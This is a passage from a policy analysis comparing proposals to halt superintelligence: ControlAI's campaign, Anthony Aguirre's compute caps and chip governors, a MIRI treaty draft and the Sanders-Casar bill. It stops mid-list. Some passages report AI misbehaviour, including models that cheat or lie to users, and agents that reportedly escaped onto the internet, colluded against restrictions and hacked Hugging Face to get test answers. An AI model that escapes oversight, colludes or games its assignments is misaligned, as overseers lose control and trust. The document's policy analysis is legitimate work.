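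ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* explains why the group chose this approach. It criticises organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, because a company can read the results and carry on regardless. It also objects to placing trusted people inside AI companies and governments, because that leaves the public out. ControlAI argues that its plan would solve the whole problem if it succeeded. This is true almost by definition, since success would mean that countries around the world had banned superintelligence and an international agreement was enforcing the ban.

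The campaign began with British lawmakers. According to ControlAI, more than 20 members of Parliament's two houses publicly supported it in less than three months, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI*, last updated in February 2026, puts the number of supporters above 100. These politicians recognised the risk of extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. This call is much less specific than the four prohibitions, and a lawmaker could support it without wanting to stop engineers from using coding models.

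ControlAI has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and has asked the British government to take a position on the British one. Neither country had passed such a law by December 2026. The policies it promotes alongside the bills are recognisably those of *A Narrow Path*, including the licences and the requirement to show that a system is safe before running it. The campaign now describes the forbidden precursors as "automated AI research and hacking", which is easier to explain to a politician than found systems. This wording may also leave out the insurance company, whose engineers do their own research and use AI only to help with the code.

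## Keep the Future Human and its limits on computing power

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay Anthony Aguirre published in March 2025, proposes regulating AI by how much compute it uses and how it combines three abilities. Compute caps are one of its four measures. Under the plan, an insurance company could keep its coding models and fraud detector because they are small and narrow. The essay expands on a 2023 edition. Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, but he wrote the essay in his own name, not as the institute's official position.

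In an endorsement on the Keep the Future Human website, Stuart Russell summarizes the essay as arguing that creating AGI is "suicidal", that people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and that they can get those benefits without it.

### What separates AGI from a tool

Aguirre reads the letters A-G-I as autonomous, general and intelligent. He thinks the worst risks come from systems with all three properties at a high level, a combination that only humans have had until now. A system can have any two and lack the third:

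- A personal assistant that books flights and fills in forms is general and autonomous, but it may do none of these things as well as an expert.
- A self-driving car can be autonomous and drive as well as a professional, but it does nothing else.
- A question-answering system can be general and know as much as specialists do, but leave every action to its user.

Aguirre counts all of these as Tool AI, provided people can control them. In its chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, Keep the Future Human compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous to use carelessly, and AGI to a pet tiger.

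The three properties tend to rise together, as Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote. It may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His definition therefore counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without supervision. By that test, the third kind of tool may be getting rare. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI model GLM 5.3 autonomously hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. This is expert work done without supervision, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the model is as good at enough other tasks to count as AGI.

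### A cap for superintelligence, liability for AGI

Aguirre says people must not build either AGI or superintelligence under present conditions, but he proposes different rules for each. He would block superintelligence with a hard limit on compute, so that rival governments could check each other's compliance.

Aguirre does not think a cap on computing power would work for AGI, because it would have to be quite low to stop every system capable of serious harm. He therefore proposes making AGI so legally risky that companies choose not to build it, and requiring any that try to get a licence.

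As a result, AGI would not be strictly illegal. A company could build it below the compute caps if it first convinced a regulator that the system would be safe and controllable. Aguirre describes his measures together as a prohibition on "full AGI and superintelligence", but they would prohibit AGI only as long as nobody could meet the regulator's standard.

### Counting the compute

The first measure would require developers to tell a government agency how much compute they used for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. They could begin with honest quarterly estimates. Later, each answer from a model would carry a cryptographic record of the compute used to produce it.

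A standards body would first have to decide which computations to count toward a model's total. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose counting every computation that could have affected the model's output. If a developer spends 8×10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and then uses that model's answers to train a small one with another 10²⁵ FLOP, the small model's total is 8.1×10²⁶ FLOP. This would stop developers from hiding a large model's compute by training a smaller one to imitate it. Failed trial runs wouldn't count if a person decided to discard them.

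The method also deals with a problem Aguirre raised in 2023, that someone might connect several networks, each below the cap. He now adds up the computation used to train them. Two networks trained with 6×10²⁶ FLOP each would be legal separately, but an answer that depended on both would exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

The rule would be difficult to apply to ordinary web text. Much of it now comes from AI models, and in principle some of their compute counts toward any new model trained on it. No developer could trace all of that compute. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material, but a company could exploit this by paying people to edit a large model's answers before training a small model on them. An agency would need rules about how much editing is enough.

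### The two caps

The second measure would forbid any model that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or that ran faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Both limits are starting points that governments could change. In March 2025, no existing system had reached the training limit.

A cluster of chips running at the speed cap would reach the training cap in 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days. The reporting thresholds are each a hundred times lower than the caps, so a cluster running at the speed threshold would reach the training threshold in the same time.

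In his footnotes, Aguirre estimates very roughly that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of the newer B200s, which together cost about $5 million in 2025. The speed cap is a hundred times higher, so it corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. A data centre of that size already existed when he published. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and by June 2025 the largest data centre had three times as many.

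These data centres would not necessarily be illegal, because the cap applies to a single AI system, and one building may run a model for thousands of customers at once in separate conversations. But the appendices also suggest using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation. Under that method, a large chatbot service could break the cap even if no single conversation used much compute. An agency would have to choose between the two readings before a cloud company could know whether it was complying.

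How much thinking the speed cap permits depends on the model. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to keep pace with a person, so the cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies to work together at that speed. OpenAI's o3 used far more compute on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Aguirre calculates that it needed about 10²⁰ FLOP/s to solve them as fast as a competent person, so the cap would have held it to roughly human speed. The cap would restrict AI less as engineers got more from the same hardware, and Bogaart and colleagues note that the performance of running models can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests.

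### Making AGI a legal risk

Aguirre's third measure is strict liability for harm done by AI systems strong in all three properties. Their makers would be responsible even if they had been careful. The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way, but a person injured by a company in the United States usually has to show that the company was at fault. Aguirre would also make the liability "joint and several", so that everyone responsible for the system is liable and they must settle each one's share among themselves. If an AGI emptied a bank's accounts, the bank could pursue both the developer and the company that ran it, without proving that either had been careless.

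Because large companies can absorb fines, *Keep the Future Human* proposes making executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop a dangerous project before it did harm.

Aguirre favors liability partly because legislators could clarify it quickly. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect, and he doubts there is that much time. But a lawsuit works only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay, and neither is certain in the disasters he fears most. He acknowledges that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks.

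A developer could return to ordinary liability through a "safe harbour" if its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe. An agency or approved auditor would check the developer's argument that the system met this condition. A system could also qualify by using little compute, and a credible estimate of its use would be enough to show this. The threshold would be no more than a tenth of the caps, so at most 10²⁶ FLOP in training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in operation.

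That route now looks too generous. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. If the threshold were set at its maximum, some of the most capable models in the world might escape strict liability because of their training compute alone. They might not escape under Aguirre's method of counting, because McCandlish's figures are for single training runs, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains, and any Claude model that learned from a larger one would have a higher total. Regulators could also set the threshold lower. McCandlish thinks 10²⁶ misses some capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended that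 regulation start at 10²⁵.

### Licences in five tiers

The fourth measure sorts AI systems by how many of the three properties they have, with a separate tier for those above a compute cap.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Perhaps a safety case, depending on risk and use |
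| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Aguirre's examples show how lenient the lower tiers are. He counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. OpenAI would have had to report the compute used to train it, which was above 10²⁵ FLOP, but would not have needed permission. Under ControlAI's proposed licences, the same training run would have required approval.

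RT-3 is much stricter. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability that something goes wrong, with a reason to believe the number. Aircraft engineers can supply such numbers, but AI developers cannot for a large neural network. He hopes mathematicians can eventually prove properties of AI systems, such as that a person can always shut one down. Such proofs are possible today for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to help extend them to longer programs.

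### Checks built into the chips

Governments could enforce the caps through the chips themselves. Aguirre wants each AI chip to sign messages with a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot read. The chip would work only with approved software, and an outside "governor" could grant or refuse permission to use the chip. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chip, but several governments could share the role, and the chip would then need signed permission from, say, three of the five.

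Stations can check a chip's location by sending it messages and timing the signed replies. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so if a reply arrives within that time, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station. Readings from several stations narrow down its position. An owner could delay the replies to make a chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

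Metered use works like a prepaid phone. The governor licenses a certain amount of computation, and the chip stops once it has used that amount. If the allowances are small, the governor can switch off a model by withholding the next one. A third check is a hardware-enforced list of the other chips each chip may connect to. Training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, so the list limits how large a cluster anyone can build. It can also limit how fast a model runs.

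Aguirre argues that companies already control hardware in similar ways. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to switch on later. He says current AI chips have the hardware for a first version of his scheme, although a robust version would need changes to future chips. The governor would see how much computation was taking place, but would have no direct access to the data or the model. He expects that checking compliance would require cooperation from only a few firms.

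An AI chip would be harder to secure than a phone. A phone's lock protects its owner from a thief, who usually has few tools and little time, but the cap on an AI chip would have to withstand tampering by the chip's own owner, who might be a government with a laboratory, many spare chips and years to find a weakness. The scheme also relies on updates to chips that people already own, and anyone planning to break the cap would have a strong reason to refuse the update.

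### From an American pause to an international agency

The appendices give an example of how this could start, beginning with the United States:

1. The US government asks companies to halt any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, citing national security. It encourages other countries to do the same, and may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, developers must register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers must add the controls, and clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s need regular permission from a governor.
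3. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that stay out cannot buy advanced hardware from members, while countries that join get technical help.
4. Chips report directly to the agency as well as to their owners. The agency agrees compute limits with its members, and these become law in each country.

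The first step covers companies based in the United States, companies that do business there and anyone using chips "manufactured in the US". Taken literally, the last category is small, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. Aguirre probably means chips designed by American firms such as Nvidia.

Only the last step produces a worldwide ban, and Aguirre thinks it would require at least China and the United States to have independently decided not to build superintelligence. The earlier steps would still be useful without an agreement, because the American government would know who had large clusters and could turn them off.

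In a footnote, he describes the earlier *A Narrow Path* as more centralised than his own plan, with all frontier development going through one international body, and as relying on outright prohibitions where he would use graduated restrictions. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will and coordination than his own. He would also ban some of the same things regardless of compute, including systems designed to escape their enclosures and systems that can improve themselves autonomously. These bans are not among his four measures, and he says little about how to enforce them, so they would raise the same questions about wording as ControlAI's.

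### What people could still have

The plan is much easier to accept if tools can do most of what people want from AGI. Aguirre points out that some of the most useful systems take far less compute than chatbots. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2×10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer could use five million times as much before reaching the cap. He expects companies to build many systems that mix narrow and general abilities, for instance by spending half of a compute budget on general training and half on a few specialised skills.

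He also wants developers to combine several AI models with ordinary software in ways that people can follow. The system could be highly capable even if none of its parts came close to AGI. For science, he would give researchers better tools instead of replacing them: "To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist". He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models like GPT-4 were enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth", even if nobody trained anything bigger.

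These are good reasons to expect large benefits under a cap, but they don't show that the benefits would be nearly as large as those of AGI. AlphaFold succeeded on a problem that scientists could state exactly and score automatically. It is much harder to make a narrow task out of choosing which disease mechanism to study, or noticing that a whole line of research is mistaken.

Aguirre expects tools to cause problems too, by helping criminals and would-be makers of chemical weapons, impersonating people, displacing many workers and producing addictive content tailored to each person. He answers the question of whether society could manage all this with "a clear...maybe". He would restrict the public release of powerful models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

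### The drawbacks Aguirre lists

Aguirre says his caps are far from a full solution to governing AI. One problem is that the same computing performance costs about 30% less each year, according to a study he cites. If that continued, the $5 million cluster at his reporting threshold would cost about $140,000 after ten years, which a small company or a wealthy hobbyist could afford. The agency would then have to watch far more people. Better algorithms would also weaken the caps, as he warned in 2023.

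*Keep the Future Human* also anticipates complaints about privacy and surveillance. A government that decides who may use large amounts of computation has, in effect, partly nationalised it. The essay treats this as much safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI, but that may not reassure people who distrust governments.

### Whether anyone has passed the cap

As of December 2026, no publicly known training run has exceeded the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4's training run used half that amount, and at the growth rate Epoch AI reports, a developer would need about five months to double Grok 4's total. Developers usually keep these figures secret, so one may have exceeded the cap without disclosing it.

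They have had the hardware. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete around 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in 90 to 100 days. Those runs would total about 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP, so a single run using the whole site would pass Aguirre's cap in a little over two months.

The first training run known to exceed the proposed cap may come soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, guessed that this model would take about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. He had previously expected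 6×10²⁷, but that figure counted operations on less precise numbers, which chips can perform faster. A legal cap would need a rule for counting different kinds of operations, such as Aguirre's proposal to count in 16-bit operations and use conversion factors for other kinds.

So far, frontier models have become much more capable while staying under his limit. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms, and some developers are considering a different measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). A company would not go below a given loss until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.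 Unlike a compute cap, this limit would still apply if a better algorithm reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its model considerably more capable.

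## A treaty to stop superintelligence worldwide

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Four other MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty based on that argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable anywhere in the world, possibly for decades.

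### From the book's claim to a worldwide ban

Developers understand so little about the networks they train that nobody can predict with confidence how one will act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Yet AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks, and some cheat or lie to their users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues therefore expect a superintelligence trained this way to have goals that conflict with people's interests. It might kill everyone, either to stop people building a rival AI or as a side effect of pursuing something else, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

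The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can guarantee what it will want" to "everyone dies", since a system might turn out well without a guarantee. The proposal does not fully defend that step, and says a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest gave lower figures, and the argument has little force for someone like Dean Ball, who considers a deadly AI takeover far less likely than 10%.

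If the danger is real, a national ban is not enough, because a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every country. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They also want to stop well before the danger appears. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

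Others had suggested treaties in 2023. One draft would have banned AI development worldwide above an agreed compute threshold. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to build advanced AI. Miotti again included a joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path*. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English treaty for such a project.

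Scher and colleagues keep the compute cap but reject a joint laboratory for now. Such a laboratory might end the race between countries, but its scientists would not know how to control a superintelligence either. They would consider a globally monitored project later, as one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

### The limits on training

The agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the working limits concern compute:

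| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP to train a new model | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further | Forbidden |

For a training run that needs approval, the developer must show the coalition's technical staff all of its code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the facility must then both approve the run in writing. The developer can use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical staff can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The staff can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

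The agreement presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. The presumption would cover a company that secretly trained a translation model with 2×10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Why the cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's

Aguirre would let companies train models with up to 10²⁷ FLOP, and would license AGI below that limit if its developer could guarantee its safety. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, because they think it could then improve too quickly for people to intervene. That requires a lower limit, though nobody knows how low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* discusses how to choose one under this uncertainty. MIRI chose 10²⁴ FLOP because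 it did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and because it wanted a margin for better algorithms, which would make models trained with the same compute more capable by the time a treaty took effect.

Their caution about a high cap has since gained support, because frontier models have improved greatly without any publicly known training run exceeding Aguirre's cap. But even a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might be too high. One reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds thought superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in just over a day. No government could realistically prevent that, so the reader wanted the plan to depend on what governments can enforce.

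The low cap makes enforcement harder. By the paper's calculations, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, reaching Aguirre's cap in two years would take 16,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 16,000 chips from its size and power use, but 16 chips fit in a couple of server cabinets.

People could keep using existing AI models, including the largest chatbots. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not recall those. The limit on further training would allow owners to make small changes to existing models but not major improvements. A company could still run DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, but could not train a new model with that much compute.

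The treaty allows this because in August 2025 no existing AI seemed able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That judgement may already be out of date. Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The training limits would not stop anyone from running such a model. Scher said in his talk that once somebody had trained a dangerous model, the treaty would need a different limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published a month after the Mythos decision, keeps the same thresholds.

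### Finding and watching the chips

Any group of connected AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the coalition monitors. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of roughly that size. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could usually stay where they were, but a university might have to move its cluster to a monitored site and use it over the internet.

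Scher and colleagues give each country 120 days to find, register and gather these clusters. But in their appendix they allow up to two years to find clusters with fewer than 100 chips, which suggests that 120 days is too short. Governments would start with the largest sites, which hold most of the world's AI chips, so the coalition could be monitoring most of the chips long before it had found most of the clusters.

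New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Scher guessed that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to countries outside the coalition would need special permission, which the coalition would normally refuse. This would give countries a reason to join. The rules would be stricter for chip-making machines, because a country could use its membership to build factories and then leave.

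Once the chips are in monitored facilities, inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would make large training runs impractical, because the groups constantly send each other updates to the model's weights during training. A chatbot service could continue, since the groups exchange little when each is answering customers' questions. Inspectors could also rerun part of a job the owner had declared and check that the result matches. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

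Aguirre would rely more on chips that enforce the limits themselves. Scher and colleagues hope for the same eventually, but think it would take another two to five years to develop chips secure enough to resist a government. Until then, they want inspectors on site.

### Restricting research

*A Narrow Path* would stop AI systems from improving AI but let people continue, whereas this agreement would restrict people too. It covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research that would make training possible outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work governments should only monitor and which they should ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research.

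If a graduate student discovered how to train a language model with a tenth of the usual compute, the agreement would probably require her to report the method through a secure government channel instead of publishing it. Her supervisor could not teach it to next year's students. Another student could still train a network to find tumours in scans, because the agreement permits research on specific applications.

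The authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on hardware would fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP training runs with only 10²² FLOP, and would not need permission. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the authors doubt is possible and consider wrong anyway.

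Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. Researchers might even find a way to build AI that needs far less compute than neural networks, and then counting chips would not help much.

This argument is strong if the estimate is roughly right and the ban has to last for decades. It is weaker for a pause of a year or two, because the thresholds would have less time to become outdated.

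The obvious objection is that governments should not decide what scientists may study or say. In the United States, a research ban could also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Scher replied that banning AI research is "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict dangerous research in other fields:

- **Nuclear weapons:** Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. In 1979, the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the law.
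- **Cryptography:** Until the 1990s, the government used export controls to restrict the release of methods for encrypting messages. A court challenge got as far as a federal appeals court but left no binding precedent.
- **Biology:** At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. In 2014, the government stopped funding research that could make viruses more dangerous, but did not ban it.

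These examples show that restricting research has precedents, and Scher claims no more than that. He acknowledges that they give less reason to think an AI research ban would survive in court. AI research is also much more widely known than bomb design was. According to Scher and colleagues, about 4.8 million students have taken the same online course in machine learning.

The ban could also slow the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Research into how a model works internally may help engineers control it, but may also show them how to make it more capable. The international office would have to decide which of these projects could go ahead.

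Each government would set its own penalties for banned research. The proposal suggests in a footnote that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

### Inspections and military force

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft, appeared on the book's website with a note that its authors were not policymakers or experts in international law. In his talk, Scher described a central agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would carry out the treaty. The November version gives more of this work to the United States and China, which would use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

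The United States and China would also be the first members of an Executive Council, which would make decisions by consensus. Any country in the coalition could ask the council to order an inspection of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But either country could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

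If a country broke the rules, the council could require closer monitoring, order it to give up chips or call for sanctions. The agreement would also cover countries that never joined. If credible evidence showed that one of them was trying to build superintelligence, members could restrict its trade, freeze its assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks or destroy its data centres by military force.

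In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes on rogue data centres. The agreement adds that an attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose and stop once the threat is over, and it cannot use the attack to take territory or change a government. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions, and the council reviews each attack afterwards.

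Scher and colleagues prefer to state all this openly because they think a clear threat deters better. They cite two precedents, the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states will attack a programme they fear. But a country outside the coalition would not have agreed to accept an attack, and might treat it as an act of war.

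The presumption about intent makes this more worrying, because on paper a country could be accused of building superintelligence if one of its companies trained an ordinary model above the cap. The conditions on attacks would give the accused country some protection, but an attacking state could judge for itself whether it had met them, and the council would review that judgement only after the attack. Abecassis has since presented the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

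### What the authors concede

Scher was confident that inspectors could find large data centres, but less sure about small ones. He called verification of the research ban "one of our big question marks", and described his list of methods as throwing everything at the problem and hoping it works. The greatest concern is a secret government project that uses a small share of a country's chips and some of its best scientists.

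The most promising method is to monitor the scientists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them essential to building frontier models. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the organisations most likely to do banned research. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

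This works only while people do the research. If AI systems did most of it, inspectors would have to know what running models were working on, in every data centre, without reading everyone's private data. Scher considers that a much harder problem, and according to the paper, it might become impossible if AI keeps improving before the agreement starts.

They also list drawbacks of the treaty. The world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. The authors reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison depends on somebody building an obedient superintelligence, which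 the authors think is unlikely with present methods.

They do not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon, so they describe a gradual route to it. The United States and China could begin by promising not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, hospitals and banks. Later they could warn each other of large training runs, then test ways of checking that limits are followed before signing anything binding. These steps would build trust, but AI would keep improving and chips would keep spreading in the meantime. Miotti warns that within a few years, building superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor it.

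Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say their plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They first wrote this in November 2025 and repeated it in the version published in conference proceedings the following July.

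## The ban written as a bill in the United States Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to build superintelligence in the United States, without waiting for a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would also outlaw AI with certain precursor capabilities, pause work on the most advanced systems and create a federal department to regulate AI.

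In March, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) to halt construction of new AI data centres quoted both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The September bill adopts the statement's demand for a prohibition but drops the two conditions for lifting it, making the ban permanent.

In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors justify the bill by citing a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

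The press release also quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards. Sanders and Casar present the bill as a way to make the companies keep those promises. That fairly describes the bill's pause, but the companies never promised to give up superintelligence permanently.

### How the bill defines superintelligence

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary released with the announcement, give two tests for superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced later that month sets a higher bar. As Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports, a system must beat human performance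 in most domains or tasks. Both versions cover more systems than the 2025 statement:

| Text | Performance required | Compared with | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the 2025 statement | Significantly better | All humans | Essentially all |
| Sponsors' summary | Equal or better | Human performance | A broad range |
| Introduced bill, as Stan reports it | Better | Human performance | Most |

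Suppose a company builds an AI that drafts contracts, writes software, keeps accounts and translates as well as a competent professional, but no better. Under the summary, it might well count as superintelligence, because an AI only has to match people, and four professions are arguably a broad range. It would probably be legal under the definition in the bill as introduced, and it falls far short of what the 2025 signatories described. The summary's wording is closer to the usual meaning of AGI.

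Neither version specifies whose performance to use as the comparison. If it is an average adult's, software passes easily in many fields, since most adults cannot program or translate Japanese. Beating the best expert in each field is much harder.

The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. That wording would stop a company from switching off one ability, selling the rest and letting customers switch it back on. Aguirre uses a similar rule to decide whether a system counts as autonomous. But a developer would also have to consider what other people might add. A model might fall short of the forbidden level by itself but reach it once somebody gave it a long-term memory and a program for dividing work among many copies. An engineer might set that up in a day, and the summary doesn't specify whether that would count as an easy modification.

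A system meets the second test if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This test resembles the definition in the MIRI researchers' treaty. A system would not need broad abilities to meet it, and one that was good only at breaking into military networks and power grids might qualify.

This test addresses the danger directly, but inspectors could not safely run it. "Undermining" is a much weaker word than "overthrowing", since a propaganda campaign can undermine a government without disempowering humanity. The summary mentions undermining only as one way of disempowering humanity, so a court would probably want evidence of the larger danger too. The treaty deals with the testing problem by limiting compute, while Sanders and Casar rely more on a list of warning signs.

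### The precursor traits

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It lists six. Reason's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these five:

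- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
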